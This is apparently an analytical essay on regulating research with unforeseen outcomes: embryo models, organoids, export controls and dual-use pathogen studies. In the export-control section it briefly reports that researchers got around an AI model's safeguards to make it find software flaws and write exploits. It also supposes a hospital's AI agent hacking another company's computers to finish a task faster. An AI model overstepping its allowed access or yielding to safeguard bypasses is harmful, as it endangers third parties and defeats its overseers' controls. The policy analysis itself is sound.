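
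The first limb alone would let scientists spend federal money on destroying spare embryos, and the second alone would let them spend it on creating embryos that they then kept safe. Neither limb applies to private money. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin used private funding to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells. Courts later had to decide whether federally funded work on such cells counted as research in which embryos are destroyed. Federal law does not limit how long a privately funded laboratory may grow an embryo.

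Three simple projects show how far the four rules differ.

| Rule | Study a spare IVF embryo for 10 days, then destroy it | Create an embryo for the same study | Grow a spare IVF embryo for 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act of 1990 | Legal with a licence, for a listed purpose | Legal with a licence, for a listed purpose | Crime |
| German Act of 1990 | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Oviedo Convention | Left to national law | Banned | Left to national law |
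| Dickey-Wicker Amendment | No federal money | No federal money | No federal money |

### Embryo models and the 2021 split

Scientists have few embryos to work with. The number that British IVF patients donated to research fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. Stem cells are far easier to obtain. Under the right conditions, they arrange themselves into stem cell-based embryo models, three-dimensional structures that imitate parts or stages of an early embryo. Laboratories can make many of these models and alter their genes to see what goes wrong in miscarriage or inherited disease.

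Embryo models are hard to regulate because nobody can be sure how far one will develop. In 2016 the ISSCR used a model's "organismal potential", roughly its capacity to become a whole organism, to decide how strictly to review the work. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues explain in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (2021) that the society dropped the test because the concept was so hard to define. The 14-day count was not much use either, because it starts at fertilisation, which embryo models never go through.

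In 2021 the ISSCR tried sorting embryo models by their parts. An integrated model contained both the cells that form the embryo itself and those that form supporting tissues such as the placenta and yolk sac, and might develop further if a scientist kept growing it. Such models needed full review by a specialist committee. A non-integrated model imitated only some tissues, and scientists normally just had to report it.

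The split divided models by their foreseeable outcome, judged from a list of cell types, because a model without the supporting tissues was thought unable to organise itself into anything like a whole embryo. The aim of the work also mattered, since the lighter category covered models "not intended to represent the integrated development of the entire embryo". A laboratory could therefore get lighter oversight partly by declaring a modest aim.

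Laboratories soon used the split. *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages*, published in 2023, describes a model of the embryo just after it implants in the womb. The scientists classed the model as non-integrated in their ethics statement because it had no trophoblast, the tissue that attaches an embryo to the womb and helps form the placenta. A Yale University committee reviewed and approved the work anyway.

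By then the reasoning behind the split was failing. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, recount that when the society drew up the 2021 rules there were only a few published models, mostly from mouse cells, and that progress then outpaced the drafters' expectations. Three developments did the damage:

- Scientists made human models that skipped the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms at about day five, and went straight to later stages. Some of these formed a primitive streak.
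- Trophoblast turned out to be unnecessary for organised growth in some models. Mouse models in rotating bottles of rich fluid formed the beginnings of a nervous system and a heart.
- Even gastruloids, which the 2021 rules classed as non-integrated, could form complex structures when scientists added the chemical signals that the missing tissues would normally supply.

The last of these is the most awkward for any rule based on what a model is made of. A reviewer could examine every cell in a gastruloid and still misjudge what it would become, because its development also depended on the fluid around it. Clark and colleagues stress that no current model is biologically equivalent to an embryo. But the models had become complex enough that cell types were a poor guide to which ones needed oversight.

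### The 2025 guidelines

In August 2025 the ISSCR stopped classifying human embryo models as integrated or non-integrated, and its *Glossary* (2025) lists both terms as retired. Every organised three-dimensional model now needs specialist review, whether or not it contains trophoblast.

| Type of model | 2021 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Placental or yolk sac tissue grown alone | Exempt | Exempt |
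| Flat, patterned colonies of stem cells | Report only | Exempt |
| Gastruloids | Report only | Full review |
| Models with either trophoblast or yolk sac precursors, but not both | Report only | Full review |
| Blastoids, which imitate the blastocyst | Full review | Full review |

ISSCR (2025) summarises the change as requiring each project to have a clear scientific rationale and a defined endpoint. The scientist must explain why a simpler model would not do and propose a time limit tied to the developmental stage under study. The limit can never be open-ended. The committee expects regular reports and can extend the limit only if the scientist has provided them.

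Under the new rules, a committee reviews nearly all models, adjusts the scrutiny to each model's complexity, and revisits its judgement as results come in. It therefore relies less on predicting, before the work begins, which models might produce unexpected results. The drawback is that many simple models now go through a committee.

The society also bans scientists from putting a human embryo model into the womb of a person or an animal. Since 2025 it has also banned ectogenesis, which means growing a model in an artificial system designed to bring it to viability. The ban applies to work "for any purpose: reproductive, research or commercial", but it still depends partly on intent, since someone must decide what the artificial system was designed to do.

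Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, welcome the revision but find a gap in it. Committees usually review one protocol at a time, so a laboratory could develop placental tissue under one protocol and a womb lining under another, both exempt, and combine them with an embryo model only at the end. Lewis and Holm propose that scientists consult the committee when they plan a step "intended, or reasonably expected" to make a later model more like a whole embryo. This wording covers foreseeable outcomes as well as purposes, so scientists could not avoid review just by disclaiming the aim. The proposal would not affect ordinary work on placental tissue.

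They also think the boundary between exempt and reviewed work is still unclear. The guidelines exempt cultures that model "specific stages of development", a phrase that could describe a gastruloid. The 2025 working group's paper lists gastruloids as needing review, but the guidelines do not include that list.

The ISSCR's guidelines are not law. They have force when a government, funder, journal or university adopts them.

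### Origin or potential

A legislator who wants binding rules for embryo models has to decide what an embryo is. The law can define it by origin, as the product of an egg and a sperm, or by potential, as anything that could develop the way an embryo does.

A definition based on how an embryo was made is easy to check, but new techniques can produce things that it doesn't cover. The British Act of 1990 originally defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to clone mammals by replacing an egg's nucleus, which involves no fertilisation. Britain's highest court ruled in 2003 that the Act covered cloned embryos anyway, and Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008. Embryo models raise a similar problem. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that research on them falls outside Britain's regulatory framework, although scientists and a charity published a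 voluntary code for it in 2024. A British scientist can grow a model to a stage comparable to that of a 15-day embryo without a licence, even though keeping an embryo that long is a serious crime.

That contrast will be harder to defend if the models improve. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* points out that some laboratories want a model indistinguishable from an embryo except in its origin. Someone who believes that an embryo matters because of what it can become has no obvious reason to care about that difference.

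Australia shows the difficulty with the alternative. Its law covers embryos created by fertilisation and anything else with a human genome that could develop as far as the primitive streak. In 2021 a team at Monash University in Melbourne reported turning adult skin cells into structures resembling blastocysts. The national licensing committee decided that these met the legal definition of an embryo, so scientists needed a licence to make them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says this kind of interpretation has effectively halted embryo model research in Australia, and advises Britain to define embryo models as distinct from embryos.

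Regulators also have trouble measuring potential. The direct way to learn whether a structure can form a primitive streak is to grow it until it does or dies, but a scientist would need permission to do that. The virologists who tested spliced bacteria in the 1970s faced the same problem, but they could feed their bacteria to mice. Some scholars have suggested an animal test for embryo models too, testing whether pig or monkey models can produce live young. Lewis and Holm object that species differ too much in how embryos implant and form a placenta for the result to establish what a human model could do.

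A third approach regulates what has grown. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models (2026)*, published in Cell in January, proposes one fixed principle, that no embryo model should ever become capable of sentience, the ability to experience sensations such as pain. Ordinary research would stop at the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that give rise to the spine and muscles. An embryo reaches these milestones at about day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56, which the paper places well before the earliest serious estimate of when sentience begins.

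This test relies on a measured result and doesn't require a definition of an embryo, and a technician could apply most of it with a microscope. Its weakness is that it uses milestones from normal development as stand-ins for sentience. A model might grow nerve tissue without forming a well-formed neural tube or limbs, and then the milestones would be a poor guide to what that tissue could do. The proposal also does little to address objections to embryo-like structures that aren't about pain, as it acknowledges.

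### Brain organoids and human-animal chimeras

Sentience is a more direct worry with brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Researchers use them to study disease, but the question of consciousness arises even if no one is trying to create it. The ISSCR exempts organoids from specialist review because it sees "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain in them. It asks researchers to watch for ethical issues as they let organoids mature for longer or join several together.

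That advice has not changed since 2021, because ISSCR (2025) updated only the guidance on embryo models. It has no rule for when research should stop. The guidelines do not specify which signs should worry a researcher or require anyone to look for them, so the absence of evidence is only modestly reassuring. These gaps exist partly because scientists have no agreed test for sentience in a dish of cells, just as they have none for a computer program.

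The rules for chimeras, meaning here animals that carry human cells, are better designed to handle unexpected results. When scientists put human stem cells or nerve cells into an animal's brain after birth, the ISSCR wants the animal research committee to bring in reviewers with stem cell expertise. The scientists must first record how normal animals behave, then try the procedure on a few animals and keep reporting any deviations. The committee can change the experiment or withdraw animals from it.

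If scientists add human cells to an animal embryo and let it develop in a womb, they must stop at set points to check how far the human cells have spread. They should also try to confine those cells to one organ. Because some outcomes would be so serious, the guidelines ban using apes as hosts for this work and breeding chimeras whose human cells might form eggs or sperm.

These safeguards work partly because an animal's behaviour can show that something has changed. If a mouse with human nerve cells behaves oddly, a trained observer can notice by comparing it with other mice. An organoid has no behaviour to compare, so a duty to monitor organoids would have to specify measurements, such as patterns of electrical activity, and scientists would have to agree on what those measurements mean.

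### Moving the limit once science reaches it

For a quarter of a century, the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists. When Parliament passed it, embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for almost two weeks, then destroying them to comply with the limit.

Experts disagree about whether embryos could survive much longer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks this has probably been possible for almost a decade, and scientists have grown monkey embryos for up to 21 days. Yet the ISSCR states that culturing human embryos beyond 14 days or the primitive streak is not currently feasible. British scientists cannot legally test this.

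In November 2024 the HFEA recommended raising the limit from 14 to 28 days. Scientists can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or termination from about day 28, so the change would close the gap between the embryos they may grow and the tissue they can obtain. Many pregnancies fail during those two weeks, and the heart and spinal cord begin to form. Longer cultures would also give scientists real embryos to compare with their embryo models. The change would affect only the stage limit, as Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that the research would be for "specific purposes that are already set out in the law".

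Opponents of a longer limit point out that scientists have been able to study the second week of development only since 2016, and that much of it remains unexplored. They also argue that a dish may imitate the womb poorly at later stages, in which case longer cultures would teach less than supporters hope. Clark and colleagues, most of whom favoured a longer limit in 2021, reported the argument that scientists should first show the public what they had gained from the original compromise. The ISSCR removed longer culture from its list of banned research that year, but only for places where the law permits it and the public broadly supports it.

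The larger objection is that lawmakers would lose public trust if they moved the limit as soon as it started to restrict research, because it would only ever have prohibited what nobody could do. People who accepted embryo research because it stopped at 14 days could fairly feel misled, and would have little reason to trust a 28-day limit. Supporters of reform reply that the 14-day rule was always a point at which society could pause and reconsider. That reply is stronger when Parliament makes the decision after a long public debate than when the scientists who want to continue make it.

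Whether the limit can be extended to 28 days depends on which of Warnock's reasons one accepts. If the concern is pain, an extension may be acceptable, because a 28-day embryo has only the beginnings of a nervous system. If the concern is that a single individual exists once the primitive streak appears, the limit has to stay where it is, because twinning stops being possible at about that time. Day 28 marks no similar change in the embryo's status, and is attractive mainly because it suits the research.

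Public opinion leans towards change, but not strongly. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48% supported a 28-day limit, 19% wanted to keep the current one, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know. In a dialogue reported by the Babraham Institute (2023), 70 people spent more than 15 hours discussing the subject and heard from speakers including scientists and ethicists. They were generally open to a modest extension but worried about misuse and about how far later changes would go. After that much discussion with experts, their views may not be typical of voters.

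Parliament has not yet changed the Act. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics scheduled the final report of its review for autumn 2026, after a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. On December 3 it updated *Public dialogue*, a web page that lets visitors explore three approaches through nine fictional conversations and presents the choice as still open. The council has said the report will set out options without advocating one, so Parliament will have to choose the stopping point.

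## Export controls and the exemption for basic research, from 1985

Export controls limit where scientists may send their results, not which experiments they may do. An engineer in California can design a better infrared detector without permission, but may need a government licence to email the design to a colleague abroad. The controls combine lists, tests of purpose and research exemptions, so the same discovery can be restricted in one laboratory but not in another.

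### Lists, catch-alls and exemptions

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules for dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

Most export controls start from a list of items, each with a code and a technical description that often includes a number. An advanced computer chip, for example, is listed if its processing performance exceeds a set level, whatever the buyer wants it for. Forty-two countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so American and European entries are similar.

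Equipment just below the listed level is often good enough for a weapons programme, so governments added catch-all controls. These cover unlisted items when the exporter knows they are going to a forbidden use, such as making nerve gas, or to a forbidden user. Under the American regulations, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", and officials can infer it when a person wilfully avoids the facts. The *Model Penal Code* treats people who avoid finding out in much the same way. A customer who pays cash for an expensive machine and refuses installation or training should therefore make a seller suspicious.

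A catch-all is a test of the customer's purpose, which the exporter has to judge. BIS can remove the doubt by notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

The exemption for basic research can free even listed technology from export controls. In the United States, the exemption grew out of a dispute over scientific conferences.

### The 1985 directive

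In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring technology through open science. According to Physics Today, the government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

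President Ronald Reagan accepted this finding in September 1985, when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

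Officials who thought a project was dangerous therefore had to classify it or leave it unrestricted. This protected scientists from informal pressure over unclassified papers. But classification is a poor defence against dangerous by-products, because someone has to notice the danger before the scientists share their results.

The directive partly allowed for this by letting agencies periodically review research in progress "for potential classification". Physics Today called the provision a loophole, and a commentator in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* complained that the administration was "once again shaking the reins of control". Both criticisms were fair, because scientists could no longer be sure that open work would stay open. Without such reviews, though, an agency would have had little chance of noticing that a project that had seemed harmless no longer was.

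### Intent to publish

BIS has its own version of the exemption, known as the fundamental research exclusion. Section 734.8 of its regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

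Research meant for publication qualifies for the exemption even if no journal ever accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), someone wants to send a doctoral thesis abroad. They can post it without a licence if the work was fundamental research, but otherwise they need a licence for any controlled technology in it, unless another exemption applies.

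A sponsor may check a draft to remove its own confidential information, or delay publication briefly to protect a patent. If the sponsor can forbid publication, the exclusion no longer applies, although it returns if the sponsor lifts the restriction.

The exclusion can make it harder for cautious scientists to consult foreign experts. If a team accidentally discovers a dangerous technique and decides to keep it confidential, the technique becomes subject to the export rules, provided it is of a kind they cover, and the team may need a licence to discuss it with a foreign expert. The team would not need a licence if it planned to post the technique online.

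Defenders of the exclusion can reply that licensing private copies of a paper achieves nothing once anyone can read it. This is a good reason to exempt published work, but a weaker reason to exempt work before publication, when secrecy could still prevent harm.

The exclusion covers only information and software resulting from the research, not physical prototypes. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that the exclusion does not automatically cover equipment or confidential information they receive for a project. A separate American rule restricts US citizens and companies from supporting foreign programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, even with technology that the export regulations do not otherwise control.

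### Deemed exports

Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the design to India under this rule. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

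Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release must actually reveal the technology. A brief look at a machine or the mere possibility of access is not necessarily enough. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

The fundamental research exclusion lets American universities run open laboratories with students from all over the world. It also discourages them from screening those students. LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance from a government laboratory in California, states that researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of their team. A sponsor who insists on a team made up only of Americans as a precaution can therefore bring the whole project under export control.

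### The European definition

The European Union's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which came into force in September 2021. The regulation has a long control list and a catch-all, Article 4, for unlisted items meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in military goods exported without permission.

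Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that an item is or may be meant for one of these uses. An exporter that learns this independently must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence from exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain from its technology list. It defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

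The American exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers intend to publish, and the European one on whether they have a practical aim. An applied project intended for publication is exempt in the United States but can need a licence in Europe until its results are public. A company that studies basic physics in secret is exempt in Europe but can need a licence in the United States.

The American test is easier to check, because a restriction on publication usually appears in a contract. The European test requires someone to judge how practical a project is, and scientists who apply for grants have good reason to promise practical benefits. The EU used the same definition in its 2009 regulation, and a Dutch dispute over whether it covered bird flu research went to court.

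The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A firm in Munich can usually show a listed design to a foreign employee without a licence. However, the regulation restricts some technical help to visitors from outside the EU when it is linked to the uses in Article 4.

### One result in three laboratories

Suppose three teams are trying to build a better camera for firefighters. Each discovers the same method of making an infrared detector good enough to meet a threshold on the control list. All three want to share the unpublished method with people from a country for which the list requires a licence.

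| Project | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| University team, free to publish | No licence, either to send the method abroad or to show it to a foreign student | Licence to send it outside the EU, because the project has a practical aim |
| Company, keeping a trade secret | Licence to send it abroad or show it to a foreign employee | Licence to send it outside the EU, but usually none to show it to a foreign employee inside |
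| University team whose foreign partner can veto publication | Licence to send it to the partner | Licence to send it to the partner |

If the foreign partner could remove only its own confidential information from the paper, the American university would not need a licence. The partner would receive the same method whether or not a licence was needed.

Now suppose the detector falls just below the listed threshold. The company can sell the method to most customers without a licence, but a catch-all control would require one for a sale to a customer it knows is building missiles for nuclear warheads.

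The method would work equally well in a missile whichever team discovered it, but its legal status depends on whether the project is secret, what the work is for and who the customer is. Only the threshold on the list is based on a property of the detector itself.

### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the list to AI models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented controls, soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on advanced chips and some model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

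The new entry covered models with private weights that had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That is roughly three months' work for 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard chip for training AI, at typical efficiency. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS also wrote a rule to cover certain weights produced abroad. BIS warned cloud companies to be careful when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handed over the weights.

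The control list entry used an input proxy, as several AI safety laws do, so a developer could work out before training whether a model would be covered.

BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, on the ground that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it, effective November 19, 2026. The repeal also removed the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

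The same November rule added a catch-all for chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies the computing power of about 760 H100 chips or more to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts to customers, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The licence requirement therefore depends on who will use the chips, how much computing power they will get and, to some extent, what they will use it for.

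### The June 2026 order

Between the announcement and the formal repeal, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, through which users could have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, among other things.

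The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

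The legal basis for the order was shaky. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet receives its answers but never sees its weights, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Officials might argue that a rival could extract the technology by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong reply: engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. A bill in Congress to give BIS power over remote access also suggests that some legislators doubt it already has that power.

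The order also fitted its stated purpose badly. Reuters (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That risk concerns particular end users, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. The reported warning was about what the models could do. Officials seem to have been reacting to something close to a measured result, and they used a power designed to restrict exports to suspicious customers because it was available.

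They could move quickly for the same reason. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). Speed is valuable when a dangerous ability appears without warning, but a company cannot prepare for a rule it first learns about from a private letter.

### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed more detailed triggers. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

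The thresholds appear in Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft uses test scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It would restrict planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the work and a 90% success rate on the steps. Other thresholds apply to agents that work in teams of 60 or more, or that can choose correctly among at least 200 software tools.

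Some of the proposed bans depend on function or use, and would cover technology for generating malicious code with AI, and high-performance agents made mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft therefore combines input proxies, measured results and purpose tests in one catalogue.

China's proposed AI export rules would not stop foreigners from using Chinese AI through apps, websites or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Public comments closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive.

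Rong points out that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0, both exceed two trillion parameters. Because of the exemption for public technology, the new controls would hardly affect Kimi K3, whose developer has released an open version, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and does not qualify. That distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable secrets in China, because nobody can protect a secret that is already out. But the commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, and the exemption works badly for that aim, since a developer cannot recall published weights or stop someone from removing the model's safeguards.

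### Unlisted abilities and innocent users

A list can cover only what its drafters know how to describe. China's draft sets precise levels for planning and tool use because developers already test for those abilities. If training produced a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, the model could be exported freely unless it was also large enough, scored well enough or fell under one of the bans on particular uses.

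The top-ten criterion is a clever way to keep a list up to date, but it measures a model's rank, not its danger. Suppose a Chinese model that can help design a pathogen ranks ninth in the world. If competitors release two better models, it falls to eleventh and no longer meets that criterion, though it is just as dangerous.

Catch-all controls can cover abilities that no list describes, but they apply only when the use or the user is suspicious. Suppose a foreign hospital buys an AI agent to manage its appointments, and the agent breaks into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish a task. A catch-all would not have required a licence for the sale, because the hospital had no bad purpose and the seller had no reason to suspect one.

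An accident can also happen without any foreign involvement. A company that trains a model in its own country with domestic staff may never export anything, so export controls would not apply, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

Governments can shorten the delay in updating lists. BIS has a temporary category for technologies it wants to control before writing a permanent entry. In January 2020 it used this category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. That would give developers clearer notice than a private letter. But someone would first have to discover a model's worrying ability and tell BIS, and export law does not require developers to look for such abilities.

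## Pathogen experiments with unplanned results, 2001 to 2017

In 2001 Australian scientists reported a dangerous discovery from a project that had looked harmless. Over the next 16 years, American officials tried to write rules that would identify similar projects before they began.

### The mousepox result

Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues wanted to control mouse plagues on Australian farms with a vaccine that would make the mice infertile. They tried to base it on mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. According to *Dual-use decision making*, one altered virus instead killed all the ordinary mice, vaccinated or not, and 60% of those with genetic resistance.

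Security specialists worried most about the vaccine's failure, because mousepox is related to smallpox and a similar change to smallpox might defeat the vaccine that people would depend on if the disease returned. The team published its result anyway. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the Australian government thought publishing the result was safer than withholding it, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what it could create.

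The researchers said that the result surprised them. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the Journal of Virology later that year that earlier work on related viruses had made it predictable. Both accounts can be true, because someone still had to connect that published work with a project about mouse fertility, and the connection is easier to see once the result is known. A test based on foreseeable outcomes therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' expertise. A panel of pest-control experts would probably have approved the project without comment, while a panel that included specialists in poxviruses and immunity would have had a fair chance of seeing the danger.

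### The Fink Report

Later in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Officials began to look more closely at how legitimate biology might help an attacker.

In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, treat it as the foundation of later American policy on dual-use biology. The committee wanted experts to review seven classes of experiment before they began. These were experiments that would:

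- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a germ more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
- make a germ spread more easily;
- change which species a germ can infect;
- help a germ or toxin escape detection;
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

All seven classes describe outcomes. Even the last depends on what the results would make possible, regardless of the scientist's aims. The mousepox result fits the first class, but a reviewer of the original proposal would have put the experiment there only by predicting that result.

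The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise it on such work. In 2007 the board defined "dual-use research of concern" as research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to cause harm. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that the government then produced no policy for almost five years, until two papers on bird flu forced it to act.

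### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. By late 2011, each team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers' stand-ins for people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes the aim as finding genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

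Here, unlike in the mousepox case, the scientists wanted the dangerous property. They made the virus more transmissible to learn how to prevent a pandemic. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, a virus that spread between mammals was their conscious object, even though it was not their ultimate aim. A purpose test would give opposite results depending on whether it was applied to the immediate goal or the final one. The final goal determines legality under the germ weapons treaty, so the experiments were lawful under it.

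The NSABB could not stop publication, but the government asked for its advice. The board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without details that could help an attacker. In March 2012, after hearing from the researchers and reading revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

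The majority had concluded that neither paper showed how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. It thought the findings could help health officials assess wild viruses and choose vaccines, and it feared that censorship would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that his virus was as harmful as its parent, and that the paper could help an attacker in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

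Eighteen experts disagreed about the properties of a virus that already existed, even though its maker could answer their questions. Reviewers who have only a proposal face a harder task. The board concluded that officials should deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready for a journal.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work in January 2012, which they later extended to a year. Fouchier had to obtain a Dutch export licence before publishing, a requirement that later led to litigation.

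### A listed agent and a listed effect

In March 2012 the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that a project had to involve one of 15 listed agents, such as H5N1 or anthrax, and be reasonably likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. The funding agency then checked the project against the board's definition and, if it met the definition, required a plan to reduce the risk. A second policy, issued in September 2014, set out how universities and other institutions with federal funding were to oversee the same research.

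Requiring both a listed agent and a listed effect kept the number of reviews down. Most work on anthrax does not make it more dangerous, and most experiments that strengthen a microbe involve one that poses little threat. But a dangerous project escaped review if it did not meet both criteria. The policies would have covered the bird flu experiments but not the mousepox project, even if someone had predicted its result, because mousepox was not on the list. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on it either.

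One of the seven effects depended partly on the purpose of the work. It covered disrupting immunity or vaccination "without clinical or agricultural justification", so a scientist could argue that work with such a justification fell outside the category, even though the altered germ would be just as dangerous.

Epstein calls the 2012 policy both broader and shallower than the bird flu problem, because it covered many agents but treated a possible pandemic no more strictly than lesser harms. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, partly addressed this in February 2013 by requiring departmental review of proposals likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It extended the rule to another bird flu, H7N9, that August. To get funding, scientists had to show that the virus they planned to make could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein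 considers this the most important of the department's conditions. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

### The 2014 funding pause

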